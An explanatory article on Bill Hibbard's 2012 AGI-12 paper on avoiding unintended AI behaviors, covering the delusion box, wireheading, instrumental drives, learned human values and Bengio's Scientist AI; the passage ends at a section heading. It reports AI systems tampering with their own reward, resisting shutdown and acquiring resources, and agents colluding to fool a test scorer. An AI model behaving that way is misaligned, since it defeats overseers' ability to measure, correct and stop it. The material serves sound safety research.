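# Bill Hibbard's "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors" (2012)

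## What problem was the paper written to solve, and how was it received in 2012?

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), by Bill Hibbard, is a short mathematical paper on how to design a powerful artificial intelligence that avoids behavior its makers did not intend. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presented it in Oxford in December 2012 at AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and published it in the proceedings. The paper proposes a machine with two stages. The first only observes the world and learns a model of it, including the people in it. The second acts, taking its goals from the values of the people in that model. Hibbard defined those goals in terms of the learned model rather than the machine's sensor readings, an idea from his longer article of the same year,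 "Model-based Utility Functions". Most later critics focused on that article rather than the Oxford paper.

A programmer can write out every move of a simple device in advance. A machine meant for a world too complex for that has to learn its own model of its surroundings and pick the actions that score best by some criterion. Its designers write the criterion but may not foresee the actions that follow from it. Hibbard thought much of the existing work on the ethics of such machines was closely reasoned but not mathematical. The mathematical papers he knew from a 2005 symposium on machine ethics dealt almost entirely with AI that reasons by logic rather than AI that learns. By 2012 the theory of rational agents offered a better tool, and three papers at the previous year's conference had used it to show how an agent can defeat its designers' purpose. Hibbard set out to use the same mathematics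 to design agents that avoid these failures.

### The agent in the equations

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent sends one action a to its environment and receives one observation o back, each from a finite set. The full record so far, (a1, o1, ..., at, ot), is the interaction history h. Writing ha means "history h, then action a", and hao adds the observation that comes back. A utility function u gives every history a number from 0 to 1. The agent also has a probability ρ(o | ha), its estimate of how likely observation o is after it takes action a. Three equations then fix everything it does:

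(1) v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a of v(ha)

(2) v(ha) = sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

(3) π(h) = the action a with the highest v(ha)

Equation 1 defines the value of a history as its utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. Equation 2 defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Because each equation depends on the other, valuing one action means considering every possible future, assuming the best action is chosen at each step. Equation 3 selects the action with the highest value. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. At γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the total. Since utilities never exceed 1, the discount also keeps the total finite, at no more than 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this case.

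The designers' intentions appear nowhere in these equations except through u. If u leaves something out, the agent has no reason to respect it.

The best-known agent of this family is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) proposed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a mathematical definition of ideal intelligence. AIXI is a reinforcement learner, meaning that each observation includes a reward, a number r that comes from outside the agent. In Hibbard's notation, its utility function is the latest reward, u(h) = r. (Hutter's version adds up rewards over a fixed lifetime without the geometric discount, but this difference doesn't affect what follows.) AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of length |q| bits the starting weight 2^(−|q|). A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a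 thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards programs that fail to reproduce the history and uses the rest to make predictions.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, though other agents can collect more reward in some environments. Nobody can run AIXI, because the calculation is not computable. Hutter also constructed a bounded version that is computable, but its computing time doubles with every extra bit of program length it may consider. Hibbard's design replaces all the programs with the single most probable one, which a finite search can find.

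Hutter's reason for using reward was that people would eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". They would do so through the rewards they gave. This works as long as a high reward means that people got what they wanted, an assumption that two of the papers Hibbard was answering challenge.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. As part of any action, the agent can program the box to turn input from the world into whatever the agent chooses to observe. The box represents the control that a capable machine in the real world will probably gain over its own sensors and the hardware that delivers its reward.

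A reward-driven agent that finds the box can set its reward to 1, the maximum, forever. Whether it will do so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the reward the agent expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P · 1, even if one counts nothing for the case where there turns out to be no box. Not using it is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, which generously assumes perfect reward in every world without a box. The first figure overtakes the second when

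P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns an average reward r̄ of 0.5, the agent switches to the delusion box once it is about 67 percent sure that the box is there. If r̄ is 0.9, it switches at about 91 percent. The estimate favours honest work throughout, so these figures are upper limits and the agent may well switch earlier. A higher r̄ raises the threshold, but for any r̄ below 1 there is some level of confidence at which the agent chooses the box. The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to become that confident, and Ring and Orseau were careful to call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems.

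Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent access to the box, and three use it. One is the reinforcement learner. Another is a goal-seeking agent, which gets utility 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and less the longer this takes. It uses the box when faking the evidence is quicker than doing the work. If faking takes three steps and the real work takes ten, a probability of 1 in 128 that the box exists is enough for it to try. The third, a prediction-seeking agent, gains utility by guessing its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to send it something predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, because its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it can't learn about the world beyond the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general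 AI. This seems to offer little safety, since an agent that cares only about knowledge has no stake in what happens to people while it gathers it.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau give reasons to think that a machine that has deluded itself into receiving maximum reward may not be harmless. The reinforcement learner needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own code, which gives the agent something to lose. In the simplified case they worked through, the best policy for a reward-driven agent with a delusion box is identical to that of an agent that aims only to keep its code unchanged. For the goal-seeking agent, they suggested that finding a safe place to use the box might involve hiding, negotiating or "eliminating threats".

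### Cheating the world instead of the senses

An agent can also leave its sensors alone and change the world so that it gets reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of litter it picks up can get more reward by repeatedly tipping over bins and collecting the litter than by keeping the street clean, and all its observations will be accurate. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued more generally that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Because humans don't share that goal, very capable agents of this type will often act in ways that conflict with what people want, Dewey argued. Dewey proposed replacing reward with "value learners", agents that start without knowing their utility function and learn it, given some specification of what counts as evidence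 about it. Hibbard's second stage, which uses learned human values, takes a similar approach.

### Harm as a by-product of almost any goal

The remaining worry does not depend on reward. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, in the talk he gave on the paper the following year (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*), was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. More computing power, energy and matter would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting people in the process. Telling the machine not to improve itself would not help much, because a capable system will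 treat the prohibition as another obstacle to work around.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made the argument more carefully. It argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but that a wide range of final goals share the same useful intermediate steps: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting better at thinking, and acquiring technology and resources. An AI built only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. People are both a possible threat and a physical resource, so the AI might cooperate with its makers while that was useful, and turn on them when it expected to calculate more decimals without them. Even a modest goal offers little protection. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to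 recheck the count, provided that the extra checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

Bostrom attached conditions that summaries tend to omit. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or that faces rivals as strong as itself, may not find expansion worthwhile. Even if we know which intermediate aims an agent will have, we cannot infer what it will do to achieve them. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist, whereas most people file their tax returns without having any drive to do so. Hibbard also objected to the word and wrote instead of "unintended instrumental actions", which an agent takes only when they raise its utility.

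Omohundro held that almost all such systems will protect their measurement of utility from corruption, yet three of Ring and Orseau's four agents use the delusion box to corrupt it at the first good opportunity. These conclusions differ because they concern utility functions that refer to different things. In the talk, Omohundro described a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can raise the number without playing chess, but this gains it nothing if its utility depends on games actually won in the world. Ring and Orseau's reward-driven and goal-seeking agents resemble the robot that values the register, since their utility depends on observations alone. Omohundro's remedy was to define utility in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. He did not explain in the talk how to do this for a machine that knows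 the world only through its observations, and Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to fill that gap.

### The prize

The Singularity Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had offered $1,000 for the best work on AI safety at two Oxford conferences, AGI-12 and a companion conference on the impacts and risks of general AI. According to Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, about 150 people attended AGI-12, and most of them also went to the companion conference. The announcement on the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) page called the award the "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper" and gave its subject as how to develop safe architectures or goals for general AI. The prize was open to "attendees" of either conference according to that page,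 but only to "presenters" according to the call in PhilEvents' *CFP* (2012). Hibbard qualified under both. The prize is unrelated to the Association for Computing Machinery's Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The institute chose the name to honour Alan Turing, who foresaw that machines might one day take control, in the centenary year of his birth.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that Hibbard had won the prize. It gave only a general reason, that the prize goes to work that raises awareness of the problem and "also makes technical progress in addressing it", and did not assess Hibbard's equations or proofs. The same issue announced that the institute would move from building a movement to doing research, which may help to explain why a paper containing propositions appealed. Hibbard also had a connection to the institute, whose executive director,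 Luke Muehlhauser, he thanks in the acknowledgements for helpful discussions. The award is good evidence that the people most worried about the problem in 2012 thought the paper was a step forward, but it does little to show that the design works.

The common claim that Hibbard wrote the paper as a research associate of the Singularity Institute is unconfirmed. The paper lists only one affiliation, the Space Science and Engineering Center at Wisconsin, and the university's report of the prize, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012), describes him as an emeritus senior scientist there. The Singularity Institute named him as one of four new research associates in the same newsletter that reported the prize. A later post, *Three new papers on AI risk*, counts the paper among the associates' 2012 publications but doesn't give the date of his appointment, so he may have been appointed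 before or after he wrote it.

Hibbard believed that a greater danger than unintended behaviour was that AI above the human level will probably be "a tool in military and economic competition between humans", with motives that set it against some of them. Such a machine would be doing what its owners intended, so a design against unintended behaviour would not protect the people it was used against. In the paper's closing discussion, Hibbard conceded that the two-stage design is "intrusive and manipulative", as he expected any superhuman AI to be, and wrote that what matters most is whether the machine's utility function is democratic or serves only a few people. He told Hobson that he was not trying to create AI, which IBM, Google, the American defence research agency DARPA or some other organisation with large resources would do, and he compared his own work to studying climate change.

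## Can an agent be built with no reason to deceive its own senses?

Hibbard implements Omohundro's remedy in two steps. The agent first learns a model of the world, then computes its utility from the state of that model.

### Choosing a model

The candidate models are programs that take in the agent's actions and produce observations. Hibbard restricts them to finite stochastic programs, which have a fixed amount of memory and may use random numbers. For any such program q, one can calculate P(h0 | q), the probability that q would produce the observations in the history h0 given the actions in h0. Suppose q ignores the actions and outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, then P(h0 | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

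The agent adopts the program that does best on fit and brevity together:

(6) λ(h0) = the program q with the highest P(h0 | q) · ρ(q), where ρ(q) = 4^(−|q|)

Here |q| is again the program's length in bits, and ρ(q) is its starting weight. By Bayes' theorem, the winner, which Hibbard calls q0, is the most probable program given the history.

Hibbard weights a program of n bits by 4^(−n), where AIXI uses 2^(−n), because he allows any string of bits to be a program. AIXI uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of its weights from exceeding 1. Without that restriction, there are 2^n programs of length n, so weights of 2^(−n) would add up to 1 at every length and to infinity overall. With weights of 4^(−n), the programs of length n contribute only 2^(−n), and the total stays at 1. This strengthens the preference for short programs, since an extra bit is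 worth including only if it makes the history more than four times as probable.

If 800 of the 1,000 observations in a history are 1s, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives that exact sequence a probability of about 2^(−722). If the program is 100 bits long, its score in equation 6 is about 2^(−922). A program that simply lists the observations reproduces them with certainty, but it is at least 1,000 bits long and so scores no more than 2^(−2000). The agent therefore prefers the short program that captures the pattern.

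### Computable, but not in practice

There are infinitely many programs, so it isn't obvious that anyone can find the best one. The companion article, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), stated that there was no known algorithm for finding it and suggested searching only programs up to some chosen length. Proposition 1 of *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* shows that, with the right length limit, this search still finds the best program.

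The proof uses the memorising program, a lookup table that outputs the recorded observations in order. Such a table exists for any finite history. If it is n bits long, its score is 1 × 4^(−n), because it fits perfectly. A program longer than n bits scores less than this even if it also fits perfectly, so it can't have the highest score. The agent therefore only needs to check the programs of n bits or fewer, which it can do one at a time. Each check ends, because it is always possible to determine whether a program with finite memory will halt.

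The procedure has too many programs to check. If the table is 1,000 bits long, there are about 2 × 10^301 candidates, and every further bit doubles the number. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book that develops both 2012 papers, says that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history and that the procedure is not practical for learning models. Its value is theoretical, in that it gives the rest of the design a well-defined q0 to refer to. A real machine would have to approximate it, and Proposition 1 gives no measure of how good the approximation would be.

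Even the exact winner may be the wrong program, because a world with random elements can produce misleading early observations. The book shows that these can sometimes keep the wrong program ahead no matter how much evidence follows. Hibbard could give a more reassuring result only for worlds that settle into the same set of recurring situations whatever happened at the start. If the candidate models are also of this type, the chosen program comes to behave very much like the true one as the history grows.

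### Utility computed from the model

Once the agent has q0, it can evaluate a possible future record h', meaning a history that begins with h0 and continues with further actions and observations:

(8) u(h') = sum over z' of P(z' | h', q0) · u0(h', z')

Each z' is one possible history of the model's internal variables that could have produced the observations in h'. Because q0 includes chance, several such histories may fit the same h'. P(z' | h', q0) is the probability of each one given h'. The designers' scoring rule, u0(h', z'), can refer to anything in the model, including things the agent never observes. If u0 is 1 when a certain door is locked and 0 otherwise, and h' makes it 90 percent probable that the door is locked, then u is 0.9.

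A picture of a locked door from the delusion box does not raise that figure, because h' contains the agent's actions as well as its observations. Those actions include telling the box to display a locked door, so under the model the picture comes from the box and is not evidence about the door. Hibbard could therefore accept Ring and Orseau's results, which concern utility based on observations alone, and still claim to have avoided the problem.

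The designers have to write u0 before the agent learns the model q0, so they can't name a variable in it. Instead they give a description, and the agent looks for a match in the model. Hibbard's example in the companion article is a utility of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, with text and images to identify him. He assumes there that someone can supply the matching algorithm. He also accepts that a description may match nothing in the model, and that the method can't work for designers who know nothing about the agent's environment.

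### An agent that guesses a hidden bit

The evidence that such agents leave the box alone consists of two small examples in the companion article. In the main one, the world has three bits, s, r and v, which change at each step as follows:

s(t) = r(t−1) xor v(t−1), flipped with probability 0.01

r(t) = s(t−1)

v(t) = r(t−1)

The operation "xor" gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The agent observes s and v but never r. At each step it makes a guess, a, and scores 1 if a equals r and 0 if not. It also has a switch, b, that works as a delusion box. When b is on, the agent sees two values it chooses instead of s and v. Its actions don't affect the three bits.

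The agent first experiments during a training period. Apart from occasional random flips, its two observations, each a single bit, repeat a seven-step cycle. Two bits can't distinguish seven positions, so the environment must contain something the agent doesn't observe. When the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, it usually finds that the cycle continued while the box was on, which is evidence of a world behind the false observations. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues from this that the agent will very probably learn the right model, though he does not call it a proof.

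One can calculate from these equations what watching is worth. Since r(t) is just s(t−1), an agent that keeps watching saw the answer one step earlier. It always knows r and scores 1 at every step. (Hibbard's book puts the watching agent's accuracy at 0.99, but any random flip has already happened by the time the agent sees s, so the noise costs it nothing.)

An agent that turns the box on and leaves it on has to predict r. Substituting the second and third rules into the first gives s(t) = s(t−2) xor s(t−3), with the same chance of a flip. An unseen flip affects four of every seven later values of s, in a repeating pattern, and cancels out of the other three. The agent's best guess is the value r would have without any flips, which is correct when an even number of the flips that affect it have occurred. If k unseen chances of a flip affect the current bit, the guess is correct with probability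 (1 + 0.98^k)/2.

| Updates of s the agent has missed | Chances of a flip that matter (k) | Probability of guessing r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.961 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.723 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.500 |

The first blind step doesn't lower the agent's score, because r then equals the last s the agent saw. But turning the box on for even a single step lowers the expected score by 0.01 one step later, and the agent gains nothing in return because the false observations don't enter the score. The agent therefore leaves the box off, which is Hibbard's Proposition 3.

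In the second example, the agent has to predict a bit that it can see, and the world redraws that bit at random every fourth step. An agent that predicts the next value from the current one is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. An agent that never sees the bit averages 0.5. Hibbard compares only these two policies, but the equations also allow the agent to look just after each redraw and spend the other three steps in the delusion box. It loses nothing by doing so, since it already knows what it would have seen.

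### When there is nothing to learn by looking

Hibbard argues that agents raise their utility by sharpening the probabilities in equation 8, which requires them to keep observing. He admits in both 2012 papers that this argument has a gap, and the second example is a small case of it. In a world without chance, an agent that has learned the rules and the current state can predict everything that follows. With the noise set to zero in the three-bit example, 0.98 becomes 1 and the blind agent guesses r correctly forever. It scores the same as the agent that watches, so the equations give an agent no reason to prefer watching or being blind.

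Hibbard replies in the book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. This is a good answer to the case of exactly zero noise, but the incentive to observe shrinks as the noise does. In the three-bit world, going one step without observing lowers the expected score by the probability of a flip. If that probability were one in a million, a sensor that used even a little energy might not be worth running.

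Better information raises utility only when it helps the agent choose a better action. If the agent scored 1 whenever r was 1, whatever its guess, its average score would be the same whether or not it used its senses, because it can't affect r. Better information will usually help a machine with work to do, but equation 8 alone doesn't guarantee this.

In all of these cases, the agent lacks a reason to keep looking but gains nothing by deceiving itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a result that isolates this point in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which responds to the companion article, not the Oxford paper. In Appendix B, they split the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function that describes what the agent has done to its reward signal. Theorem 22 shows that if the utility function depends only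 on the inner state, the delusion doesn't affect an action's value, which is the average utility of the inner states the action may lead to. The three-line proof covers an agent that acts once. It doesn't require noise, so the result also holds in a predictable world.

Agents might also cheat by rewriting their own utility function. Hibbard's Proposition 4 in the companion article rules this out if the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, the discount rate is constant, and the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. The agent judges any proposed change by its present utility function, and by that standard a successor with different aims does no better. In an essay on artificial and animal minds, Tomasik (2014) similarly argued that an agent has no reason to corrupt its beliefs and goals if it uses its current ones to evaluate an action before taking it. Tomasik called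 the argument speculative and thought that specifying the goals would remain extremely hard.

### Who writes the utility function?

That difficulty is also Everitt and Hutter's main objection. They find Hibbard's case against wireheading convincing, but note that people must write the utility function by hand. This may be manageable for chess, but it is much harder for a task like making people happy. The function must also take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input. If that representation is a neural network that its designers can't interpret, they may not be able to find the chessboard in it, and a happy person would be even harder to find. A reward-driven agent avoids both difficulties because people only have to reward what they like, but it has an incentive to wirehead.

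The objection is strong because it concerns the algorithm for matching descriptions to the model, which the companion article assumes exists. The Oxford paper tries to avoid handwritten goals by taking goals from the people in the model. Everitt and Hutter instead proposed that an agent learn its utility function from reward, under a constraint that removes the incentive to tamper with the evidence.

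Their Example 23 shows that a utility function over states of the world is not enough by itself, because the agent's tampered reward signal is also part of the world. If the utility function counts the signal after tampering, the agent gets maximum utility by fixing the signal at 1, and it behaves like the reward-driven agent the design was supposed to replace. A careful programmer would not write such a function on purpose, but an agent that learns its goals from reward could arrive at it, since the function fits every reward the agent receives, genuine or faked. A further theorem in the appendix shows that if tampering can change utility only slightly, the incentive to tamper is also slight.

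According to Everitt and Hutter, Hibbard told them privately that his model-based functions differ in spirit from the functions in their theorem. They answered that a similar argument seems to cover both kinds of function. Both sides are partly right. The score in the three-bit example depends on the guess and on r, not on the faked observations, so the reasoning of Theorem 22 applies to it. But the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to deceive itself, whereas Hibbard wanted to show that it has a reason not to, which requires a world that keeps producing new information.

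Three years earlier, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) addressed another doubt, that the method depends on an accurate model. He agreed that it does, but argued that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He also compared his agents to a person who avoids drugs because he can foresee that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife.

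The pistol example offers limited reassurance, because a model that is accurate about pistols can still be wrong about a particular camera. Suppose an action makes the camera show a locked door, and the agent has no other evidence about the door. "This action locks the door" and "this action changes the picture" then fit the history equally well, and equation 6 selects whichever takes fewer bits to write. The agent in the three-bit world could tell the difference only because the cycle continued while the box was in use. Without such a clue, an agent could deceive itself even if it had no motive to.

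### Trained systems that tamper with their scores

Recent evidence suggests that the problem is real for systems trained on reward, but Hibbard's remedy is hard to apply to them. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models on rewards that the models assigned to themselves. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05; with outside grading, both figures were about 0.20. Models that still graded themselves, but whose grades didn't count, overrated their summaries by less. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together in July 2026 to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a hacking test, often because their own tasks had turned out to be impossible. Equation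 8 can't be applied directly to such systems, because it needs a model whose states the designers can refer to and a place to put u0. A language model trained on reward has neither as a separate part. The reward has shaped its weights, and it contains no explicit utility function to rewrite in terms of the world. Developers can still follow the principle behind Hibbard's design by basing rewards on results that the system can't fake, but they then have to protect the scorer from attacks like those METR describes.

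## How would the machine learn human values before it is allowed to act?

Hibbard argues that nobody should write the utility function by hand. In the Oxford paper he relies on a survey of the psychology literature by Muehlhauser and Helm, who concluded that people can't write down their own values accurately. His book describes one of the experiments, in which researchers asked men which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred, then sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. A machine that took its goals from such explanations would be relying on reasons people had made up afterwards.

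Hibbard takes his alternative from machine translation, where programs built on rules written by expert linguists translated badly and programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. He had already drawn the comparison in April 2012, eight months before the conference, in an exchange published as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). The analogy only partly helps him. A translation program can learn from examples of right answers, in texts that people have already translated, but a program learning values has only what people say and do, which mixes what they care about with mistakes, habits and lies.

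Learning values from evidence like that would take a very powerful AI, but such an AI is safe only if it already has human values. Hibbard calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Muehlhauser had objected in the dialogue that "capability does not imply motivation", meaning that a machine able to learn what people value need not be motivated to act on it. The two-stage design uses this distinction, since the first stage can learn human values without being motivated by anything in the world.

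### An agent that only reports

Hibbard calls the first-stage agent π6 because it consists only of equation 6. It takes a history h0, then finds and reports λ(h0), the program that best explains that history. It does not include equations 1 to 3, which predict futures and choose actions.

A history without any actions would teach π6 little about how people respond to a machine, but π6 can't safely act itself. Surrogate agents, which are separate AIs of about human ability, act in its place. Hibbard assumes they are safe. They talk with people and show them things while π6 watches, for as long as the designers decide. Hibbard adds in the book that each surrogate deals with only one person and never with another surrogate, so that none of them can build a model of society as a whole.

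According to Proposition 2, π6 will report λ(h0) accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions. To prove this, Hibbard treats the score in equation 6, P(h0 | q) · ρ(q), as if it were the agent's utility, and the report as its only action. The score depends on the history and the candidate program. The history is complete before π6 starts computing, so no report can change it. A false report therefore can't raise the score, and π6 can reach the maximum only by finding and reporting the best program. Hibbard adds that h0 may well contain enough information to work out what people plan to do with the model, but π6 never does so because it makes no predictions.

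Hibbard granted that the result may seem obvious, but it depends on scoring the model against the past. If the designers instead scored π6 on how well its model predicted the following year, a report that led people to live more regular lives would earn a higher score, and the agent would have a reason to manipulate its readers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in systems that only answer questions. If such a system maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions, making the world more predictable might be a good strategy.

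### Gaps between the proof and a real machine

Proposition 2 is about a formula, but a computer evaluating it would need time, electricity and memory. The computer would also have to search selectively, and it would find better programs if it had more hardware. If the search were a capable, goal-directed process that could affect the outside world, acquiring hardware would raise its score even though h0 never changed. The proof excludes this by defining π6 as having one action, but it doesn't show that a physical machine would be limited to that action. Hibbard says later in the book that real agents are part of their environments and depend on them for resources.

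The surrogates bring back a smaller version of the circularity, because the design needs AIs that are already safe and can converse at a human level with everyone concerned. Restricting each surrogate to a single person makes it hard for it to plan anything on the scale of a society, but it could still deceive or exploit that person. Thousands of copies with the same flaw would do the same thing without communicating. The surrogates also limit what π6 can learn. It learns from how people respond to machines of roughly human ability, but the second-stage agent will be able to do things no surrogate tried, so the model has to extrapolate for those actions.

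The proposition also does not cover what people do with the report. A program that predicts how each person will respond to each message would be valuable to an advertiser or a secret police force. In the book, Hibbard proposes being open about the design and having people agree by contract to be modelled in return for having their values count, but he still calls this "an area of social risk". Honest users would also face a problem, because the history ends before anyone has read the report and so contains no example of how people behave once such a model exists.

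### Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also propose a powerful system that models the world without acting in it, which they call "Scientist AI". Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to build it, and the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

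Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset and answer questions with probabilities. Its training would never reward an answer for what happens after it is used. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition "consequence-invariance". The reasoning, which is close to Hibbard's, is that changing the world can't improve the score if the score depends only on data already collected.

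Unlike π6, this system makes predictions, including predictions about the effects of its own answers, so its forecasts can make themselves true. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, and a forecast that it will survive can keep depositors calm, so either would be correct. If the system could choose between them, it would be steering events even though its forecasts were correct. Bengio and colleagues give that choice to separate code, which would follow explicit rules that people can inspect.

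They also try to close the gap between a formula and a trained machine. Real training stops short of the perfect predictor, so they ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous one on the way. Their theorem gives an upper limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share at most a hundredfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training favours them, but it measures neither quantity. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic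 Risks* doubted that a system this powerful could have no goals. The reader argued that it would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could develop where its model failed to fit reality. Bengio and colleagues accept that training might produce a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network, and their case depends on this being rare.

Their guarantee, like Proposition 2, does not cover misuse by people or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. LawZero is currently researching such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Bengio believes the predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026. Hibbard attempted the same step with his second-stage agent, πm.

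### Asking modelled people to rate the future

The agent πm acts in the world by equations 1 to 3, and it uses the learned model q0 both to predict what will happen and to decide how good it would be. For the second purpose it questions the people in the model. In the simplest version, it simulates a future z' and asks a modelled person d, living at the end of it, to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1:

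(9) ud(z')(hd(z')) = sum over z'' of P(z'' | z') · w(z'') / sum over z'' of P(z'' | z')

Here hd(z') is what happens to d in that future, and ud is d's values expressed as a utility function. Each z'' is one way the conversation could continue until d answers, and w(z'') is the rating d gives. The division excludes cases where d doesn't answer within the time limit. If d would answer 0.7 with probability 0.6, 0.3 with probability 0.2, and otherwise not at all, the estimate is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. For small children, the book has πm ask the modelled parents or guardians.

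The modelled people judge one future at a time, so nobody has to state general principles. The method also answers part of Everitt and Hutter's objection that designers may not be able to find a happy person inside an uninterpretable model. The designers don't need to know how q0 represents a person, because πm reaches the modelled people through the same channel the surrogates used with the real ones.

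However, the method relies heavily on the rating w(z''), which is what a modelled person would say and may differ from what that person values. Bengio and colleagues keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true" for a similar reason, while equation 9 treats the claim as fact. People who know how the system works would also have a motive to exaggerate. Hibbard compares the 0-to-1 scale to "one person, one vote" because nobody can contribute more than 1, but in a plain average, someone whose honest ratings of two futures are 0.4 and 0.6 gets five times as much influence over the choice by answering 0 and 1.

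Hibbard himself points out a worse flaw in equation 9. The agent could get high ratings by changing the people who give them, for instance by operating on their brains so that everything pleases them. He admits in the book that a proposal he published in 2001, to reinforce machines for signs of happiness in human faces and voices, was open to the same abuse. His solution is to have the future z' rated by people as they are now, in the present state of the model, z0:

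(10) ud(z0)(hd(z')) = sum over z'' of P(z'' | z0) · w(z'') / sum over z'' of P(z'' | z0)

To compute this, πm runs two copies of q0, one at the present and one at the future. It turns the future copy into an interactive display with sound, which the modelled person in the present copy explores freely and then rates. Under equation 9, someone the agent had operated on might rate life at 1. Equation 10 instead uses the rating of the same person before the operation, who may well rate the result near 0.

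The agent can't be certain of the present state either, so it averages over every version of the present that fits the history:

(11) ud(h0)(hd(z')) = sum over z0 of P(z0 | h0, q0) · ud(z0)(hd(z'))

It then combines the ratings of different people:

(12) u0(h', z') = sum over d in D0 of f(ud(h0)(hd(z'))) / |D0|

The result is the scoring rule u0 that equation 8 requires. D0 is the designers' list of the people alive when πm starts work, and |D0| is their number. The list is fixed so that the agent can't raise the average rating by creating people who are easy to please. If newcomers counted and ten people rated a future at 0.5, the agent could raise the average to 0.95 by creating ninety people who rate everything at 1. The book also assigns a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead by the time their rating is needed, because dropping dissatisfied people from the average would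 reward the agent for killing them.

Equation 10 removes the benefit of changing the judges, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing people. If smokers today would welcome a future without their craving, πm has an incentive to bring it about. The same holds for any less innocent change that people would approve of in advance.

Hibbard concedes that modelled people see a future without living it, and that real human values lack the complete and consistent preferences a utility function requires. The display also covers only a short stretch of time and shows only what an observer could see through π6's sensors, so a slow or hidden harm might not appear in it. Hibbard wants γ close to 1 so that ratings of later moments keep their weight.

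### Does the average protect the worst-off?

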